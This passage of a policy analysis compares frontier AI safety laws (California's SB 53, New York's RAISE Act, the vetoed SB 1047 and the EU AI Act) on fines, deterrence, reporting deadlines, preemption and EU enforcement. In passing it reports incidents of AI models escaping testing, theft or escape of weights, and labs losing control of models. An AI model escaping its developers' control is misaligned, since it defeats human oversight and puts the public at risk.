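None of the state texts defines a violation, so courts would have to decide how to count them. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to run five safety tests on every model. It skips two of them for each of three new models, then states in each model's transparency report that it ran all five. A court could treat this as one continuing failure to follow the framework, or it could count six skipped tests and three false statements as nine violations.

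Under SB 53, the maximum would be $1 million for one violation and $9 million for nine. Under the final RAISE Act, nine violations could cost $25 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the eight subsequent ones. The developer would argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it happens after a court has punished an earlier one. On that reading, all nine would be first violations and the limit would be $9 million. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text left the same question open, with more money at stake. Nine violations of the June 2025 text could have cost up to $250 million.

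A developer that files an incident report 30 days late has probably committed one violation, not 30, because New York's legislators wrote a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements but not for late incident reports. Once the deadline has passed, the developer therefore saves little by reporting sooner, although a longer delay may count as a more severe violation.

California courts have sometimes counted violations generously under other laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. SB 53 leaves less room for this because a developer publishes only a few required documents each year. But if a company repeated a false safety claim in advertisements, the state could count violations in a similar way under consumer protection law,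 and the total might far exceed SB 53's $1 million.

### Whether fines of this size deter

A simple way to test a fine is to multiply it by the chance that the company will have to pay. Breaking the law is profitable if

gain from the violation > fine × chance of paying it

Suppose the $30 billion company has promised a safety test that would delay a new model by a week. It expects the model to earn $1.5 billion a year after costs, so the delay would cost about $29 million. If it skips the test, there is a 40% chance that officials find out, a 50% chance that the Attorney General then sues and an 80% chance that the state wins. The chance of a fine is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. These probabilities are invented, but changing them would barely affect the result for the state laws.

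| Text | Maximum first fine | Expected cost at 16% | Chance needed to outweigh $29 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | $1 million | $160,000 | Impossible |
| June 2025 RAISE text | $10 million | $1.6 million | Impossible |
| SB 1047 | $20 million | $3.2 million | Impossible |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | $144 million | About 3% |

Under all of the state texts, a first fine would not exceed the gain from the violation, even if punishment were certain. For the expected fine for a later violation to match the gain, the chance of the maximum fine would have had to be 96% under the June 2025 RAISE text and 48% under SB 1047. The actual chance under SB 1047 would also have been lower than under a similar rule without conditions, because the state would have had to prove harm or imminent danger. Under the final RAISE Act, the maximum fines for the nine violations total $25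 million, which is still less than the cost of one week's delay.

Small fines can be enough to enforce duties that cost little to meet. If preparing an incident report takes $20,000 of staff time, a $1 million fine outweighs that cost once the chance of paying it passes 2%. But a company hiding an incident usually wants to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit, which can cost far more than the paperwork. The tenfold cut in SB 53's maximum fine therefore matters most for violations that save a company a moderate amount, such as a few hundred thousand dollars, and makes little difference to a decision about delaying a flagship model.

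CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says SB 53 "sets a high bar" for reportable incidents, so the chance of a fine for not reporting is also low. A larger penalty would have no effect on events that fall outside the definition.

### Reputation, lawsuits and court orders

The usual reply is that a large company worries less about the fine than about the business it could lose as a result. An official finding that a developer lied about safety could cost it government contracts and business customers. In the example above, the fine and these other losses together would have to reach about $180 million, or 0.6% of the company's annual revenue, to deter it at a 16% chance of punishment. Losing a few major customers could cost that much.

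This reply is strong for public violations, such as a missing framework or a false statement in an interview, but weaker for violations that outsiders cannot see. The state receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and a company may be able to settle a case without admitting wrongdoing. Customers may also stay with a developer they distrust if its model is the best available.

Lawsuits can add to the cost of a violation. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns companies' lawyers that whistleblower cases under SB 53 can be expensive. Victims of an attack could use a violation as evidence in a negligence suit. California courts can presume that someone was negligent if they broke a statute and caused the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. A court might not apply that presumption to SB 53, since a missing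 document rarely causes an injury directly.

An injunction could be the most powerful remedy. A court order to stop offering the model for ten weeks would cost the company about $290 million. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text let the Attorney General ask for such an order when a release created an unreasonable risk. If the state used another law to get an injunction over a breach of SB 53, the judge would be more likely to order the developer to run the missing test or correct its statement than to withdraw the model.

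So the reply has some merit, but much of the pressure it describes comes from outside the enacted laws. The laws add to that pressure by creating public promises that a company can be caught breaking, but they do much less to deter a company that expects nobody to notice when it breaks them.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If the group was right and a court counted the release as one violation, OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million.

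California's largest known action is Attorney General Bonta's November suit against OpenAI, but press accounts do not mention a claim that the company broke SB 53. The case may test whether general laws can deter AI companies before anyone tests SB 53's fines.

New York cannot enforce the final RAISE Act until January 2027. The older text was in force for eight days in March 2026. The Attorney General could apparently have sought its fines of $10 million and $30 million during those days, but there is no sign that this happened.

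### Why larger fines might weaken safety plans

Higher fines would not necessarily make developers safer. The enacted laws already give developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks, and a fine of $900 million for each broken promise would make that reason much stronger. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text had less of this problem because they imposed a duty to prevent unreasonable risk, which a developer could not avoid by promising less.

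Legislators could avoid most of the problem by raising only the fines for false statements and hidden incidents. A developer cannot escape the duties to tell the truth and report incidents by writing a weaker framework. Violations of those duties are also the least likely to be caught, so a small fine deters them least. CalMatters's list of the recommendations that Newsom released in November includes broader incident reporting and licensed auditors, but no increase in civil penalties. Those changes would make violations more likely to be caught, but for the company deciding whether to delay its model by a week, the fine would still be $1 million.

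## How closely California and New York match

A large frontier developer can meet most of the final RAISE Act's requirements with documents it already prepares for SB 53. New York copied California's definitions and disclosure rules almost word for word, then added a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, registration, fees and an office that can write rules. Neither act requires anything that the other forbids. But each state can change its law independently, and Congress may override parts of both.

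### Identical, compatible and conflicting rules

Two differently worded rules are compatible if a company can obey both, usually by following the stricter one. A developer that reports an incident on the second day meets both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. Rules conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other, for example if one state required a company to publish a document that the other required it to keep secret.

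| Subject | How the two acts compare | What a large developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve core definitions | Identical except for numerals and cross-references | Apply one test |
| Transparency reports, redactions, false statements | Nearly identical | Publish once |
| Frontier AI framework | Compatible; New York wants each subject "in detail" | Write for New York |
| Incident reports | Compatible; New York's deadline is shorter | Report to both states within 72 hours |
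| Summaries of internal-use risks | Compatible; New York must agree to an unusual schedule | Use New York's schedule |
| Frontier-specific employee protections | California only | Follow California |
| Registration, ownership statement, fees | New York only | File and pay in New York |

The new article in the New York State Senate's text has ten sections. Five closely follow SB 53 (definitions, transparency, reporting, loss of equity, and the relationship to other duties), and a sixth adapts its penalties. The other four, on territorial scope, exemptions, disclosure statements and rulemaking, have no counterpart in the California law.

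New York even copied California's reasons for acting. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has ten legislative findings, and each closely matches one of SB 53's sixteen. One of the ten lists "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI. New York left out six of California's findings, including those on whistleblowers and on sparing smaller companies.

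A vague framework might satisfy California's law but not New York's, which requires detail, so Morrison Foerster slightly overstates the similarity in calling the required frameworks identical.

The acts avoid a conflict over confidentiality, the most likely source of one. California's limits on releasing incident reports and internal-use summaries bind state agencies, so a developer can send the same documents to New York. Both acts also let developers redact documents to comply with "any federal or state law". If California later banned publishing some technical detail, a developer could cite that ban to redact the detail from its New York documents.

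### One developer's documents in 2027

Suppose a privately owned large developer has complied with SB 53 since 2026. During 2027, it revises its framework once, releases two models and has one reportable incident. In October, a new investor buys 6% of the company. The table shows the documents New York would require, assuming the first reporting period for internal use starts in January.

| Document | 2027 date | Number | Can California's version be reused? |
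|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | 1 January | 1 | No |
| Revised framework, with justification | March | 1 | Yes, if detailed enough |
| Transparency reports | May and November | 2 | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | 30 April, 30 July, 30 October | 3 | Yes |
| Incident report | 13 August | 1 | Yes |
| Updated disclosure statement | October | 1 | No |

The developer can use seven of the nine documents in both states and must prepare the other two only for New York. It can publish the framework and transparency reports once, on its own website, but must send the three summaries and the incident report to each state separately. The summary dates follow Department of Financial Services guidance, as described by National Law Review, and the last quarter's summary is due in January 2028. California lets the developer adopt the same schedule by giving written notice.

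If a developer establishes at 9 a.m. on 10 August that it lost control of a model and someone was injured, its incident report is due on 13 August in New York and 25 August in California. Both states ask for the same four pieces of information, so waiting for California's deadline saves no work. New York's act is ambiguous about whether the 24-hour alert for imminent danger replaces the 72-hour report, but the department says it does not, according to Infobae.

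California requires some paperwork that New York does not, such as notices telling safety staff about their rights. Because the laws overlap, a developer can violate both with a single failure. If the company hid the August incident, each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

### Later changes in either state

New York copied California's words instead of referring to California's statute, so an amendment in one state has no effect in the other. If California lowered its compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 would need a transparency report there but not in New York.

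New York can change its disclosure requirements more easily than California, which needs a new statute for most changes. DIGIT can add requirements by rule, and the act mentions follow-up information after an incident as one possibility. If DIGIT required a detailed follow-up a month after each incident, the developer in the example would have to prepare a third document just for New York.

That makes New York more likely to introduce the next difference. The radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul is looking for ways to build on the RAISE Act. But if California's legislature adopts the 48-hour incident deadline that a state agency recommended in November 2026, California will have the shorter deadline. Such changes would give developers more work, but the two states' laws would not conflict as long as developers could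 still follow the stricter rule.

### Accepting a federal reporting standard

Under SB 53, Cal OES can accept a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules if the standard is about as strict as those rules or stricter. The standard must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that wants to use the federal standard must tell Cal OES. If the standard no longer qualifies, Cal OES must withdraw its acceptance.

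New York copied this clause, but each state compares the federal standard with its own rules. A federal rule with a 10-day deadline could qualify in California, where the limit is 15 days, but would probably fail in New York, where it is 72 hours. A developer would then have to report under the federal rule and also file in New York.

It is unclear whether Cal OES has accepted any federal standard. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, so only narrower rules or guidance could qualify. DIGIT cannot accept a standard until January 2027.

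### Federal law, federal contracts and local rules

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The final RAISE Act has no such clause, but this makes almost no difference because valid federal law already overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution. Both acts also keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

California's clause on federal contracts matters more. A military contract might forbid a developer to acknowledge a model that it supplies to the government. Supplying the model counts as deployment, which normally requires a public transparency report. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of such a contract. New York's act lets the developer redact details to protect national security but still requires a published report. If New York's act covered the model, the developer would have to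 break the contract, break the state law or persuade a court that federal law excused it. This is the clearest conflict either act could produce, and it would be between New York and the federal government rather than between the two states.

SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot require these developers to write separate safety plans for the city, although it can still apply general rules, such as fire codes, to AI companies. New York's act has no such clause, so New York City could try to pass its own frontier rules. To block those rules, developers would have to argue that the state act implicitly bars them.

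### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The task force would have to win in court to displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

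In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The commission's theory would be harder to apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act without a federal scheme for frontier safety reports that they could conflict with.

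Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with a compute threshold, a revenue threshold and an incident deadline much like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and the AI company xAI.

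Only Congress can settle the matter by statute, and it has moved away from a complete ban on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

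The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. If "new" refers only to duties that states adopt after the federal law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stay in force, but DIGIT could not add to its reporting rules. If it refers to any duty beyond the federal ones, the core of both acts would be preempted.

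On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn this ban into "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. A federal deadline of 72 hours, for example, would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's. It is harder to say which state's law is more protective overall, since California protects whistleblowers and New York has a specialist regulator. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it was unclear who would compare state laws with the federal one, or whether they would compare whole laws or single provisions.

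*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Senate bills usually need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In early December 2026, both state laws still stood, and a federal law that would replace them looked less likely than it had in the summer.

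### A national standard or a patchwork

Cooley sees a "meaningful convergence" between the two states and considers a single compliance programme feasible. The nine documents in the example support this view. A developer can write its shared documents to New York's stricter requirements and use them in California too. It publishes its framework and transparency reports online, so people in the other 48 states can read them. Other legislatures have borrowed the template. Utah's bill is one example, and Illinois has enacted a similar law that adds independent audits.

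The opposing view is that small differences add up. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reported concerns about a "compliance patchwork" as the bills moved through their legislatures. New York's later rewrite removed many of the differences behind those concerns, but new differences could still arise. If ten states copied New York's registration rule, a developer would have to file ten ownership statements and pay for ten regulators, and it could be fined ten times for breaking one promise.

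The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but that count includes every kind of AI bill, so it is a poor guide to the cost of complying with two similar frontier laws.

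Matt Schruers, the group's chief executive, gave a better example of conflicting rules at a December panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable conflict. His warning that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses also applies less to these acts, because both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

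For now, the two laws work as a national standard for disclosure by the largest developers, but any state can complicate it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and opposed broad preemption. Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those risks are the subject of both acts. His position is a good argument for a federal frontier law, but not for suspending state laws before Congress replaces them with equivalent duties.

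## Comparison with the EU rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce the dangers they find, and the European Commission can test those models itself and take them off the market. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require documents similar to those filed in the EU but set no minimum level of safety. A developer can therefore reuse much of the wording of an EU filing in California and New York, but the filing does not count as compliance in either state. The vetoed SB 1047 was closer to the EU rules than its successors are on most substantive points.

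### How a model comes to have systemic risk

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. The provider (the EU's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

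Suppose a company begins a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations on 1 March 2027 for a model it plans to sell in Europe. It already knows that the run will exceed 10^25, so its notification is due by 15 March. The same model would not count as a frontier model under California's or New York's law.

The EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a provider can argue that its model poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument under Article 52, the model keeps its classification. Neither state law gives the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations a similar chance to argue that the model is harmless.

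The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It considers the model's abilities, size, training data and number of users. The distilled model that cost $6 million, which both state laws miss, could therefore face the full EU duties if it proved capable enough. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation but must offer new reasons.

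The EU rules have no revenue test. The laboratory with $3 billion in funding and $20 million in sales would have to meet every obligation for a model trained with more than 10^25 operations that it offered in Europe, though the Code of Practice lets small companies comply in simpler ways. The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

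### The four duties in Article 55

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay"
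- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The main difference from the enacted state laws is the second duty, which requires a provider that finds a serious danger to reduce it, whatever the provider's own policy allows.

The EU AI Act also covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. A model that manipulated millions of voters could pose a systemic risk under the EU rules, but not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or the final RAISE Act.

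The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, do not appear to have changed these rules. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes later dates for high-risk AI systems and new bans on certain sexual content, neither of which concerns the 10^25 threshold or Article 55. Accounts of the Commission's enforcement since August still rely on the original articles.

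### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Article 55 does not define what counts as adequate, but the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one detailed interpretation. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of such companies at 5 to 15 worldwide.

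The Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55, which requires it to show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). If a company signs, the Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether the company keeps to the Code. Signing is not a complete defence, because the chapter itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

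Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself either. To fine a signatory, the Commission would have to show that the company had also violated the AI Act. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, by contrast, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework.

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced it would not sign. Many of the smaller firms on the list may not have signed the safety chapter, because it is optional for companies that neither build nor intend to build models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

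### Safety frameworks

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice write a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the frontier AI framework in the state laws. Both documents set danger thresholds, describe the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, and assign responsibility inside the company. But the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires its framework to be "state-of-the-art" and to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable.

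The company must set risk tiers to decide which risks are acceptable, and justify them. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which neither California nor New York requires. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before release.

The developer that tests for biological dangers with a multiple-choice quiz would have trouble complying with the EU rules. Its quiz is worse than its competitors' tests, so its framework isn't state of the art, and it would find a 95% threshold hard to justify when its own scientists say the quiz misses the most dangerous abilities. The same framework is lawful in California and New York. The EU standard still leaves the company some leeway, because the company proposes the tiers and the Commission would have to show that the company's reasoning was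 inadequate.

The EU also gets fuller access to the framework. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework or an update. Each update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. California and New York give developers 30 days to publish a change and have no specific right to see what a developer redacted.

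Signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or a near miss suggests that the risks from a model are no longer acceptable. In the reassessment, they must record each departure from the framework and the reasons for it. The states require an annual review but do not specify what it must cover.

### The confidential model report and the public transparency report

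Before a signatory places a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong and how large its safety margins are. It also documents the tests and safeguards, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The Code lets a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and receives an interim version first.

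The state transparency reports are written for the public, unlike the EU's model report. In them, a large frontier developer summarises its risk assessments and can leave out how its safeguards might fail. The EU report is closer to the signed compliance statement that developers would have sent to California's Attorney General under SB 1047.

Europeans outside the AI Office may learn less under the Code than Californians do under SB 53. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 has no such condition, so publication does not depend on the company's view of what the public needs to know.

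The states also require more information about models that a company uses only internally. The EU duties apply to models placed on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that used such a model in its Dublin office might therefore bring it under the Act. The model from the earlier example, which can rob a bank and which engineers use only in San Francisco and New York, would probably stay outside the Act, but Cal OES and DIGIT would both receive a summary of its risks.

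### Incident deadlines

The Act requires reports without undue delay, and the Code sets fixed deadlines for them. These deadlines do not bind a company that has not signed the Code, although the law firm BCLP attributes them to the Act.

| Event | Code of Practice | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, on the same condition |
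| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, usually only after an injury | 72 hours, usually only after an injury |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident | 72 hours, on the same condition |
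| Imminent danger to life from a reportable incident | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The Code's reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for infrastructure incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's for deaths, but a company that took the full 72 hours to report an attack on a power grid would miss the EU's two-day deadline.

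The range of events that developers must report matters more than how quickly they must report them. In the earlier example, a developer finds strong evidence on 3 March that thieves have copied its model's weights, and nobody has been hurt. Under the Code, the developer would owe the AI Office a report by 8 March, but neither state would require a report.

A company that has not signed the Code could dispute even this, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not the theft of weights. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

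The first EU report can be short because more reports follow. While an incident is unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Neither California nor New York requires such updates.

### Independent external evaluation

The AI Act requires providers of very capable models to evaluate them, but the evaluators don't have to be external. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, correctly says that the Act's text does not mandate third-party evaluations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists that the Act does oblige these providers to have outside experts test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description fits the Code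 rather than the Act.

Under the Code, a signatory must use qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two conditions applies:

1. The model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a model that has already been through the process.
2. The company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

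A company that relies on either condition must justify this in its model report. California and New York require no such explanation.

The Code also requires that evaluators have adequate access, information, time and computing resources. An evaluator working under terms as restrictive as those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigators could argue that the company had not kept this commitment.

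These rules do not fully answer the objection that the profession is too young. In June 2026, eleven months after the Code was published, the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), what independence and qualifications evaluators should have. Until the AI Office settles this, a company has some freedom to choose a friendly evaluator or to claim that it could not find a qualified one.

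### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a series of steps that can follow one another:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. A company that ignores the request or misleads officials risks a fine.
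2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and the recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) allows independent experts to do the work.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

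No official in California or New York can order any of this under the enacted frontier laws. Even a recall would not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

Mondaq adds that Article 75a, which was not in the 2024 Act, lets the AI Office inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems. These are the systems within the AI Office's exclusive competence, which include those that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office may therefore be able to carry out an inspection over a chatbot when the Commission's powers over the underlying model would not allow one.

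The Commission has so far used the first step. On 24 August it sent a "simple request for information", as *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes it, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some concerned copyright and training data rather than safety.

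Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation, but Virkkunen said in November that information requests come first and that opening investigations was also possible. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that on 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

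Virkkunen also told ECO that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, whereas an official in California had concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's threshold. But Virkkunen conceded that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, so the EU's broader reporting duty did not guarantee that officials heard about every incident.

The legal basis for these inquiries is open to challenge. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say that the Act's research exemption covers testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

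The exemption covers testing "prior to" a model's release, so it protects OpenAI's unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market. It also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test its models on the open internet. The Commission's reading is plausible, but it would bring a model under the Act because of an accident rather than a decision to sell it, and a court may find that hard to reconcile with the text.

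By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced any model evaluation, restriction or fine under these rules. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urged EU leaders to take the full series of enforcement steps if necessary, and to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office's capacity is limited. Before the enforcement powers began, Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

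### One developer's EU filing in Sacramento and Albany

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and prepared everything the AI Office requires for a new model.

| EU document | Under SB 53 | Under the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Reusable once the developer publishes it and covers all ten subjects | Reusable if the developer also adds detail |
| Model report | A source for the public transparency report | A source for the public transparency report |
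| Incident report | Same facts, in a separate report to Cal OES | Same facts, in a separate report to DIGIT, often sooner |
| No EU equivalent | Internal-use summaries, notices of employees' rights | Internal-use summaries, ownership statement, fees |

Of the EU documents, the framework is the easiest to reuse under the state laws, but it could still fall short of New York's requirements. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of the company's processes, while New York requires a framework that describes them "in detail". The developer would also have to assess its models against the states' casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk, and an EU analysis of a cyberattack might not estimate casualties or damage.

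The model report cannot serve as the transparency report, because the developer gives it to the AI Office in confidence. The developer can instead publish a summary of it, adding the basic facts that both states require, such as supported languages and intended uses. The developer does not need to repeat the tests, which are most of the work.

Neither state can accept an EU incident report in place of its own, even when the EU report contains more information, because Cal OES and DIGIT may recognise an equivalent reporting standard only if it is a US federal one. EU material could supply most of the content for four of the nine documents that New York required from the developer in the earlier example: the framework, the two transparency reports and, if the event also counted as an incident in the EU, the incident report. The developer would have to write the three internal-use summaries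 and the two ownership statements from scratch.

The state laws and the EU rules are more alike in the documents they require than in the legal duties they impose. CSIS finds four measures in all nine approaches it compared: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. That list makes the enacted state laws look closer to the EU rules than they are, because under SB 53 mitigation means following safeguards that the developer chose for itself. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine overstates the differences. She argues that the two laws have little in common beyond being governance frameworks, but she compares SB 53 largely with EU rules for high-risk systems, such as conformity assessments, which are separate from the duties in Article 55.

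### SB 1047 on the same scale

| Point | EU Act and Code | SB 1047 | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside standard for safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release at an unacceptable or unreasonable risk | Signatories commit not to | Banned | Allowed if the developer's framework permits it |
| Official access to the unredacted safety plan | Automatic for signatories | On request | No specific right |
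| Required outside check | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Annual compliance audit | None |
| Report of stolen weights before anyone is hurt | 5 days, under the Code | 72 hours | None |
| Officials can change the compute threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required ability to shut down every copy the developer controls | No | Yes | No |

In the first six rows of the table, SB 1047 is closer to the EU rules than SB 53 and the RAISE Act are. The strongest similarity is that both hold a company to a standard it doesn't set itself, which is "reasonable care" in SB 1047 and "adequate mitigation" in the EU rules. Both standards are vague, but they let the government argue that a company's plan is too weak. The outside checks are less similar, because SB 1047 would have required an audit of the company's compliance, while the EU rules call for an evaluation of the model.

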